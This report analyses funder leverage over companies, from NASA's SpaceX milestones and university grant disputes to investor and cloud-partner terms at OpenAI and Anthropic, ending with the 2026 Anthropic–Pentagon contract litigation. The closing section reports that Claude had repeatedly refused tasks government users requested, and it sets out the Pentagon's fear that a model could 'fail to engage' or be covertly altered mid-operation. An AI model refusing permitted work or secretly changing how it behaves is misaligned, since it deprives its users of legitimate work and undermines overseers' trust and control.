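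The flexibility of other transaction agreements helps whichever side has the better alternative to a deal. Pfizer used one in 2020 to supply 100 million doses of Covid vaccine for $1.95 billion, and it left out march-in rights. Pfizer had turned down American research money, so it had little reason to accept research conditions.

### SpaceX, Moderna, Tesla and Solyndra

NASA's commercial cargo programme is the best example in favour of payment by milestones. In 2006 the agency picked SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler to develop vehicles that could supply the International Space Station. It paid a fixed sum for each milestone a company met, such as a design review or a new round of private funding, and nothing for missed ones. Kistler failed to raise the private money it had promised, so NASA ended the agreement in 2007 after paying $32 million of a possible $207 million.

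SpaceX received a total of $396 million from NASA, spent about $450 million of its own, and reached the International Space Station in 2012. It kept its designs and sold launches to other customers. NASA estimated in 2011 that developing the rocket in-house would have cost the agency between $1.7 billion and $4 billion, while SpaceX had spent about $300 million on it.

NASA's bargaining position later weakened. In December 2008, when SpaceX was close to running out of cash, NASA awarded it $1.6 billion for 12 supply flights and could probably have demanded a good deal in return. By 2025 the government relied on SpaceX to carry its astronauts, because NASA had retired the Space Shuttle in 2011 and Boeing's rival capsule had returned without its crew in 2024. When President Trump threatened in June 2025 to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts, Musk announced that SpaceX would retire the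 capsule that carries the astronauts, though he withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported that a government review then found most of the contracts too important to cancel. Milestones had protected NASA's money while SpaceX was developing the vehicle, but they could not provide a second supplier afterwards.

The government had more success with Moderna through a patent it owned than through the conditions on its funding. In 2013 DARPA awarded the company up to $25 million for work on messenger RNA. In 2020 the health department committed about $955 million to developing Moderna's Covid vaccine and another $1.5 billion to the first 100 million doses. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped to design the vaccine, but Moderna named only its own employees as inventors when it applied for a patent on the genetic sequence. NIH insisted that three of its scientists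 were also inventors. Co-ownership would have let the government license the patent to other manufacturers without Moderna's consent. Moderna dropped the application in December 2021 without conceding that the NIH scientists were inventors.

NIH scientists and their academic partners had also invented a way to hold the coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. In 2022, Moderna paid $400 million for a conventional patent licence to this method and agreed to pay royalties on later sales. The payment equals about 1.1% of the roughly $36 billion the vaccine brought in during 2021 and 2022, and march-in rights played no part in it. Even the free licence on funded inventions can be hard to use, because an agency has to know which patents it covers. The campaign group Knowledge Ecology International found in 2020 that Moderna had not disclosed DARPA's support in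 any of its patents.

A company can end the conditions on a public loan by repaying it early, as Tesla did. The Energy Department lent Tesla $465 million in January 2010, on conditions that included Musk keeping at least 65% of his shares. The department also received options to buy about 3.1 million shares at $7.54 each, which it could use only if Tesla still owed money late in 2018. In May 2013, as its share price rose sharply, Tesla raised money from private investors and repaid the loan nine years early. The conditions ended and the options lapsed. The options would have been worth nearly $250 million at that month's share price of about $87, but they had served their purpose of encouraging early repayment.

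The solar manufacturer Solyndra had drawn about $528 million of a government-guaranteed loan when it went bankrupt in 2011. It had broken a loan condition in December 2010, which gave the Energy Department a reason to stop the funding. Instead, officials agreed in February 2011 that investors who provided another $75 million would be repaid that money before taxpayers. Dewatripont and Maskin's model of the soft budget constraint predicts this kind of rescue. The department's inspector general later concluded that Solyndra had misled officials.

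Neither loan was typical. By late 2014 the department had lost about $780 million on a portfolio of more than $30 billion and had collected $810 million in interest, before counting the government's borrowing costs. This suggests that a public lender can absorb a large failure if it makes enough other loans.

### Whether public money draws in private money

Sabrina Howell, in *Financing Innovation* (2017), compared small companies that narrowly won Energy Department research grants with companies that narrowly missed them. The department ranks the applicants in each competition, so companies just above and just below the cutoff should be similar. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. It also increased patents and revenue, with the strongest effects among companies that had trouble raising money. Howell's evidence suggests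 that the grants helped because they paid for prototypes, not because winning one signaled quality to investors. The much larger second grant, about $1 million, did little to attract venture capital.

Large defence budgets show a similar pattern. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025), Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied industries across the OECD and companies in France. Governments may fund industries that are already doing well, which would distort a simple comparison, so they used changes in defence research spending, which depend more on wars and politics than on an industry's prospects. They found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% increase in research that companies paid for themselves.

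Jessica Bai, Shai Bernstein, Abhishek Dev and Josh Lerner studied 755 government programmes for financing new companies in 66 countries between 1995 and 2019. Innovation, measured by top patents, rose after the programmes began, according to Claburn (2026) in *Uncle Sam considers buying a seat on the Titanic*. This is weaker evidence of cause and effect than Howell's, because a government may start a programme when the local industry is already growing quickly. Many of the programmes required private investors to match the public money, and often gave those investors better terms than the state got.

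All this research measures innovation and investment, not leverage. If anything, Howell's result suggests that a successful grant reduces the government's leverage, because the company can then turn to private investors.

### Who should get the reward

Mariana Mazzucato argues in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that states take the biggest risks in new technology and then let companies keep the reward. Her best-known example is the iPhone, which uses the internet, satellite navigation and a touch screen. Public agencies paid for early work on all three, and the phone's voice assistant, Siri, grew out of a DARPA project. She wants governments to keep a share of the patents or equity, or to make loans whose repayments rise with the borrower's income.

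Mazzucato has also argued that a government stake in Tesla could have covered the loss on Solyndra. The gain on the 3.1 million shares in Tesla's loan agreement would have covered less than half of that loss in May 2013. If the government had kept the shares into the 2020s, the gain would have covered the loss many times over, but few finance ministries would have held them that long.

Josh Lerner argued in *Boulevard of Broken Dreams* (2009) that officials tend to choose companies badly because they face political pressure and often don't know the industry. He preferred programmes in which private investors pick the companies. Israel's Yozma programme, which began in 1993, put $80 million into ten venture funds and let the private partners buy out the state's share at cost plus interest, which most of them did. Israel deliberately gave up the profit because the chance to keep it attracted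 skilled investors.

Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi dispute Mazzucato's history in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020), arguing that she counts the state's successes but not its failures. They also deny that paying for an early component amounts to creating the product that later used it. Some economists add that the state already gets its return through taxes. Mazzucato replies that companies such as Apple are very good at avoiding them.

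The critics are right that a list of winners is weak evidence of the average return, but that doesn't explain why a government that is a project's only willing funder should ask for nothing if the project succeeds. Yozma suggests that a state can ask for more from recipients who have no other source of funding, but has to offer generous terms to those who do.

Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, made a version of Mazzucato's complaint in 2025 when he proposed that the government claim up to half of the royalties on universities' federally funded patents. Chan and Tierney (2026), in *Is The Government's Claim To University Patent Royalties A Better Deal*, see possible benefits for universities, including stronger enforcement of their patents. Allen (2026), in *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*, thinks that managing federal research like a government venture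 fund would be a serious mistake. Whatever the proposal's merits, universities would find it hard to refuse, because federal money paid for 55% of their research spending in fiscal 2024 ($64.7 billion of $117.7 billion, according to Chan and Tierney).

### Columbia and Harvard

The Trump administration used that dependence as leverage in 2025. In March it cancelled $400 million in grants and contracts with Columbia University, which it accused of tolerating antisemitism. Two weeks later Columbia agreed to restrict masks at protests, hire 36 officers with powers of arrest and place its Middle East studies department under a senior official. The administration did not restore the money until July, when the university also agreed to pay $221 million and accept an outside monitor.

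Columbia paid more than half of the sum it was trying to recover. It was also protecting its future grants, since federal research money came to about $1.3 billion a year, around a fifth of its revenue. In settlements later that year, Brown committed $50 million, Cornell $60 million and Northwestern $75 million.

In April 2025, Harvard rejected a longer list of demands, and the administration froze more than $2.2 billion in grants. The university had an endowment of about $53 billion and got only around 11% of its revenue from federal research money. It sued, and that September Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the cuts were illegal retaliation. Her ruling restored more than $2.6 billion, and payments have resumed, according to KSAT's *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (2026).

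The administration also threatened Harvard's tax exemption and tried to stop it from hosting foreign students. In August 2025 Lutnick told the university that his department planned to march in on its patents, as IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025) reported. GAO confirmed in February 2026 that no agency had ever issued a march-in order. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), the law firm Jones Day nevertheless says the administration's recent announcements suggest it is willing to use march-in as a threat.

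Bargaining theory would predict that the university with the better fallback would hold out, and Harvard did. But this is far from a controlled test, because the government asked more of Harvard, and Harvard may have thought it had a stronger legal case. Both universities also depended on federal money far more than a frontier lab does.

### The constitutional limit

The Supreme Court set the main limit on funding conditions in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had offered money to fight HIV abroad, but only to organisations with a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several groups objected that this would force them to profess the government's opinion and could alienate the people they served. The Court sided with them, six to two. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government may choose which activities to pay for, but may not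 use its money to regulate what recipients say outside the funded programme. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that the government may choose partners who share its aims and that nobody had to take the money.

The limit protects speech, but many conditions concern conduct. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court let Congress withhold funds from universities that shut out military recruiters, because Congress could have ordered the universities to admit them directly. By the same reasoning, an agency that funds a lab's research could require safety tests on the resulting model. The limit on speech conditions would still bar the agency from requiring the company to endorse government policy in its other work. A condition on which customers may buy the model would be harder to assess, and the 2013 decision might not help the lab much.

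Recipients who challenge a cancelled grant also have to sue in the right court. The Supreme Court indicated in August 2025 that disputes over money from cancelled NIH grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award damages but usually can't order an agency to continue a grant. The government relies on this in its appeal against Harvard. Its lawyer told the judges at a hearing on 5 October 2026 that there was "no First Amendment right to money", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). Harvard's lawyer replied that retaliation for speech is more than a contract dispute. *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court* (Villani, 2026) reported that the judges seemed to favour his argument. They had not ruled by late November.

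Other recent decisions have mostly gone against the administration. On 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear *Trump v. Thakur*, which leaves an order in place for researchers who lost grants because of the viewpoint their work expressed. Researchers without a free-speech claim still have to go to the claims court (Legal 500, *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review*, 2026). On 3 December the appeals court in Boston refused to suspend a separate judgment that effectively bars agencies from ending awarded grants solely because the president's priorities have changed (Ferrarin, *1st Circ. Won't Halt Mass. Ruling Foiling Grant Terminations*, 2026). The appeal in that case continues.

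The administration is also trying to change the grant rules. The American Hospital Association reads a May 2026 proposal as letting agencies alter or end awards unilaterally and abolishing existing appeals (Singh 2026, *US schools, research advocates urge withdrawal of proposed rule on federal grants*). A Harvard official said the proposal would affect more than a trillion dollars of spending (Sweet 2026, *University opposes changes to federal-grant guidelines*). Congress has barred the White House budget office from finalising the rule through 11 December, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). More than 100 organisations have complained that the NSF and the Education Department are proposing similar rules, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026).

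Such a rule would expose recipients to new demands from the government once they had hired staff and bought equipment. Applicants who expect this will ask for more money in advance or decline the grant. Frontier labs with private investors can do without the grants, so the government would gain most of its new power over university researchers who have no other funder.

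## What private investors and cloud partners obtain

Frontier labs can do without public grants because private investors fund them, but those investors also set conditions. Venture capital firms, which buy shares in risky young companies, usually ask for board seats and vetoes over major decisions such as a sale. They invest in rounds, so the founders have to return to investors for more money. They also want a liquidation preference, the right to recover their money before the founders receive anything if the company closes or is sold.

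Suppose an investor pays 10 for preferred shares that it can convert into 20% of the company. If a buyer pays 15 for the company, the investor takes its 10 back first and leaves 5 for everyone else. If the buyer pays 100, the investor converts its shares and takes 20. Converting is worthwhile at any price above 50, so the preference matters only when the company sells for less.

Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg examined 213 venture investments in 119 companies for *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003). Investors held a board majority in about a quarter of cases, founders in about one in seven, and neither side in the rest. Investors could take full control if the company did poorly, but if it did very well they gave up most of their control and kept their share of the profits.

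By that pattern, investors in a very successful lab should have large stakes and little control, which is broadly true of OpenAI and Anthropic. But the labs' largest backers are technology companies that never had much formal control to give up. They wanted a customer for their computers and access to the models, and they got both through commercial contracts.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. It became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and received a share of profits and a licence to the technology, but no seat on the board. The licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's non-profit board alone would decide when the company had reached it.

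That board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and told Microsoft only shortly before the public announcement. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who wanted to follow him, and most of the staff threatened to go. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days after his dismissal, following an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Microsoft had no vote in these decisions, but it had influence because it could hire the staff.

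Microsoft then received a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities in the United States and Europe were examining the partnership. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it.

Microsoft had the most leverage over OpenAI in 2025, when OpenAI needed its consent to turn the commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. OpenAI was under time pressure because SoftBank could cut a promised investment by up to $10 billion if the conversion wasn't finished by the end of the year. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, then worth around $135 billion, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion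 of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models now runs to 2032 and includes models developed after AGI. An independent panel must confirm any claim that OpenAI has reached AGI.

Microsoft made concessions too. It gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, and it let OpenAI serve American national-security customers through any cloud. Until then, a government had needed Microsoft's cooperation to use OpenAI's models on another company's servers. In April 2026 the two companies agreed to make Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and to let OpenAI sell all its products through other clouds.

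The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, not Microsoft, appoints and removes all of OpenAI's directors, although its 26% stake is slightly smaller than Microsoft's. Stokel-Walker notes that a memorandum with California's attorney general confirms this power and lets the foundation's safety committee halt the release of a model. The attorney general had no investment in OpenAI but could have opposed the restructuring.

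### Amazon and Google in Anthropic

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. Amazon has paid in about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion. Amazon could own 23.6% if it converted all its loan notes into shares, but it chose not to waive an ownership cap that prevents this. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Google has accepted a cap of 14.99%.

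Anthropic has also promised to spend money with two of its investors, at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. The minimum owed to Amazon is about six times what Amazon has invested. Both companies sell Anthropic's models and compete with them. Cloud marketplaces, including Microsoft's, brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The cloud companies keep a fee on each sale and can see some of Anthropic's prices.

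Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, described this pattern in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* in January 2025, after studying Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies obtained various rights to consultation, control and exclusivity, and received confidential technical and business information. They also required the labs to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud. The staff warned that such terms could make it expensive for a lab to change supplier and could leave other developers short of computing, but they did not conclude that the partnerships were illegal.

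Much of the promised money depends on results, as in an ordinary staged investment. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, while Amazon's further payments depend on computing capacity. Anthropic redacted the targets. The chip designer Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic instead of cash rent for its equipment. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a breach of the agreement.

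These contracts give suppliers more influence than their shares do, although Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, points out that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Using them could be expensive. Amazon and Google had a combined paper gain of roughly $260 billion at the listing price, so a supplier that crippled Anthropic would destroy much of its own investment. Amazon's threat to let Anthropic fail therefore has the same weakness that Dewatripont and Maskin found in large funders.

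### What Anthropic's public shareholders can decide

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote. Anthropic set out the arrangement before its listing:

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stock-market investors and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
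| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The trust chooses four of the seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three. Since the founders' single Class F share carries a majority of the vote, they can fill those three seats even if every other shareholder objects. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the founders also hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting some stock options, so outside shareholders have less than the 49.9% of the vote that the table suggests. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic has warned them the structure could obstruct a takeover or an attempt to remove directors.

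Public shareholders can still sell their shares, make proposals and vote as a class on charter changes that would specifically harm their class. Delaware law also lets holders of at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation sue directors for failing to balance profit against the company's other duties. But directors have a strong defence if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision and reached a conclusion that a sensible person could approve. The public-benefit duty thus makes it easier for Anthropic to turn down a profitable contract on principle, but it doesn't protect the company against a government order.

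Shareholders have no say in who runs the trust. Existing trustees appoint new ones for renewable one-year terms, and one of the five positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so it would have to act through the directors it elects. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. He also found no explicit rule on who has the final say over releasing a powerful but dangerous model.

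The trust's power is also limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the arrangement as letting founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. If so, Anthropic's staff have a power over the trust that investors with tens of billions of dollars in the company lack. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and their special share has gone, so no single election could replace the whole board. A government that wanted to change Anthropic's policy through its owners would have to persuade the founders or the trustees, and buying shares on the stock market would not help it much.

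### How private and public funders differ

Private funders can make longer promises than a research agency, even though governments can accept a lower return and so should be more patient. Congress usually approves spending one year at a time, and a new president can change priorities. A venture fund typically has about ten years to return money to its own investors, and Anthropic's contract with Amazon lasts until 2036. But the long promises in Anthropic's cloud contracts are mostly Anthropic's promises to pay.

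Investors ask for things that a lab can price, such as a share of profits or a minimum purchase. Governments often want to decide how a model may be used or who may buy it, and a lab that objects on principle may refuse whatever the financial terms. Investors who don't get what they want can refuse to join the next funding round, and cloud companies can limit future capacity. Anthropic warns that its cloud suppliers may put their own computing needs first. An agency can withhold contracts and grants, which are small by comparison, but its government can also withhold permits and export licences.

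Only governments can regulate labs and their investors. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board while under scrutiny from competition authorities that had put no money into the company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, so officials can put pressure on a lab through its suppliers, whereas investors have no comparable way to put pressure on a government.

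Investors answer to their own shareholders or clients, while officials answer to legislatures, voters and courts. This gives investors more freedom in the conditions they attach to funding. An investor may require a lab to stop criticising a politician, but the Supreme Court's limit on funding conditions would probably prevent a government agency from doing the same.

### Independence from government, or a reason to seek its favour

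On the day of Anthropic's IPO, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," and added that the company's stronger finances strengthened its resolve, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic had already refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, which is stronger evidence of that resolve than a promise made on the day of a listing. It had raised $30 billion earlier that month, far more than it could lose in government contracts.

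Private money also gives labs reasons to stay on good terms with officials. Reuters reported in March 2026 that some of Anthropic's investors wanted it to calm the dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its Stargate data-centre project at the White House in January 2025, where President Trump promised to help it get electricity. That October, OpenAI asked the administration to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. As a lab promises to spend more on buildings and chips, it has a greater need for permits, power and a government that doesn't interrupt its sales.

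The evidence supports both claims, because private money protects a lab against some government threats and exposes it to others. A rich lab can turn down a $200 million contract and survive an interruption for longer. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand before the listing, and Zinner estimates that it kept about $117 billion from the share sales. At October's rate of revenue, losing every sale for three months would cost it about $20 billion, or 8% of those two sums combined. But cash cannot replace an export licence, and a company with roughly $900 billion of spending commitments cannot stop selling indefinitely. Nolan found that Anthropic lists nationalisation among the risks to its business.

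Investors may also put the most pressure on a lab when a dispute is going badly, because they stand to lose the most then. At Anthropic, the business partners have no vote and the founders can outvote everyone else. The founders' control probably matters as much as the money did, since a company with the same bank balance and an ordinary board might have settled.

### The tightening of late 2026

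If private money gives labs the freedom to refuse, that freedom depends on investors continuing to fund them. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI cut its fundraising target from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion after reassessing investor demand, and it accepted a lower valuation than it had wanted, according to Nairametrics. It also delayed its stock-market listing and asked banks to raise money from wealthy individuals and small investors.

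Anthropic had an easier time in the same market. Its shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, even as American share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They slipped below the offer price within days, but Anthropic already had the money, so its new shareholders bore the loss. Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?* suggests that this loss may make investors more demanding when OpenAI tries to list.

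This was a mild test of the private fallback. According to figures in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), OpenAI's new valuation was still about 47% higher than in March, and SpaceX and Anthropic had together raised more than $156 billion in two listings since June. In the earlier bargaining example, a collapse of private capital cut the lab's fallback from 70 to 20. If this autumn's events cut it only to 65, the ministry's result would rise from 20 to 22.5, a change nobody could detect in a real negotiation. The episode is therefore weak evidence on whether labs concede more to governments when money is scarce.

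Cash a lab already holds is more secure than money investors have promised. Anthropic keeps its cash even if investors change their minds, and that cash would cover about three and a half years of payments at the $70.7 billion due in the year from September 2026, before counting any revenue. At the listing, Google and the chipmaker AMD paid $12.5 billion of the money they had promised earlier, but Google's remaining $10 billion still comes with conditions. If those include the revenue targets that Rijo describes, a government order that cut Anthropic's sales could also cost it some of Google's money.

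OpenAI is more exposed because it still has to raise money from investors who can refuse. Google's lab is the least exposed of the three because its parent can fund it from advertising and cloud profits. Some of the money OpenAI raised as an alternative to one government's funding came from another government, since Abu Dhabi's MGX joined its latest round.

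## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over contract terms

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic accept a contract clause it didn't want. The dispute is the best available test of the leverage a government has as a customer, because the two sides already had a working contract, they disagreed about only two uses of the product, and the lawsuits that followed made their private emails public.

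### The 2025 contracts and the two disputed uses

In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies to pay for prototype AI tools for combat and office work. OpenAI signed in June, and Anthropic, Google and xAI signed in July. Anthropic's two-year agreement had a ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

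Defence agencies used Claude Gov, a version of Claude with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers face. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). While both limits were in force, the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a top-secret facility clearance.

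In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee, so a promise to obey existing law would not prevent them. He objected to using Claude in autonomous weapons on the practical grounds that it was not reliable enough and a mistake could kill people.

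Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, saw the limits as Anthropic claiming control over military operations. He later testified that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation overseas. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

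### The deadline and the bans

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

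Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

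The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

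### What the two statutes allow

Hegseth relied on two laws. The older one, section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, lets him exclude a supplier from national-security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. Before acting, he must determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and tell Congress which alternatives he considered.

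The second law, section 4713 of the title on public contracts, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Civilian agencies can use it too, and it covers information technology more broadly. Its definition of supply chain risk includes "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. An agency normally has to notify the supplier and consider its response before acting, but it can act at once if national security is at stake, as Hegseth said it was. A supplier has 60 days to challenge the decision in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on 9 March.

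Both laws can affect Pentagon contractors, but neither covers their other business. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation* reports that, according to government lawyers, the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software, even for Pentagon work. The Pentagon went further under section 4713 and banned contractors from using Anthropic's products in any work for the department. Under that ban, an aircraft maker could not use Claude on a fighter contract but could still use it to design airliners. Hegseth's post of 27 February would have barred both uses.

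| Measure | What it stops | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision not to buy | The Pentagon's own use of Claude | Available throughout, subject to normal contract law |
| Section 4713 designation | Use in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon | Upheld on 25 September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Section 3252 designation | Supply to national-security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Struck down on 27 August |
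| President's order | Use by any federal agency | Blocked |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | Blocked; the government admitted that it had no basis in law |

The broadest measures lasted about a month, until Judge Lin suspended them and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

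### Judge Lin's ruling

In her final ruling on 27 August, Judge Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon had worked with the company under the same two restrictions for two years without recording a supply-chain concern. It recorded one only after the disagreement became public, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Michael's memorandum also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had increased.

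The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. Judge Lin answered that the private talks had been respectful throughout and that Michael was still pursuing a contract after the designation. She thought the government would probably have made a deal after punishing Anthropic publicly.

Judge Lin also held that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition, because openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or change a model after delivery, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before use. The government offered no contrary evidence and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Judge Lin replied that many suppliers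 could do that, and that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version.

The government had also skipped required steps. Hegseth never told Congress which milder measures he had considered. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract. The government violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to correct Michael's account of its technology before the ban.

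Anthropic did not win every claim. Judge Lin rejected its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only temporary steps or none. Her ruling also leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, concluded that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude under the statute when it trains the model to refuse tasks. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that motive was irrelevant under this law. In his view, the two court decisions are compatible because section 3252 concerns an "adversary" and section 4713 concerns any person (RedState).

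Katsas also found that, because Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude had more than once refused tasks that government users requested.

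The majority rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond, although Anthropic (2026) had told the court that it received the determination itself only on 19 March, ten days after suing. The majority considered any procedural failings harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Judge Lin had refused to assume this in her case.

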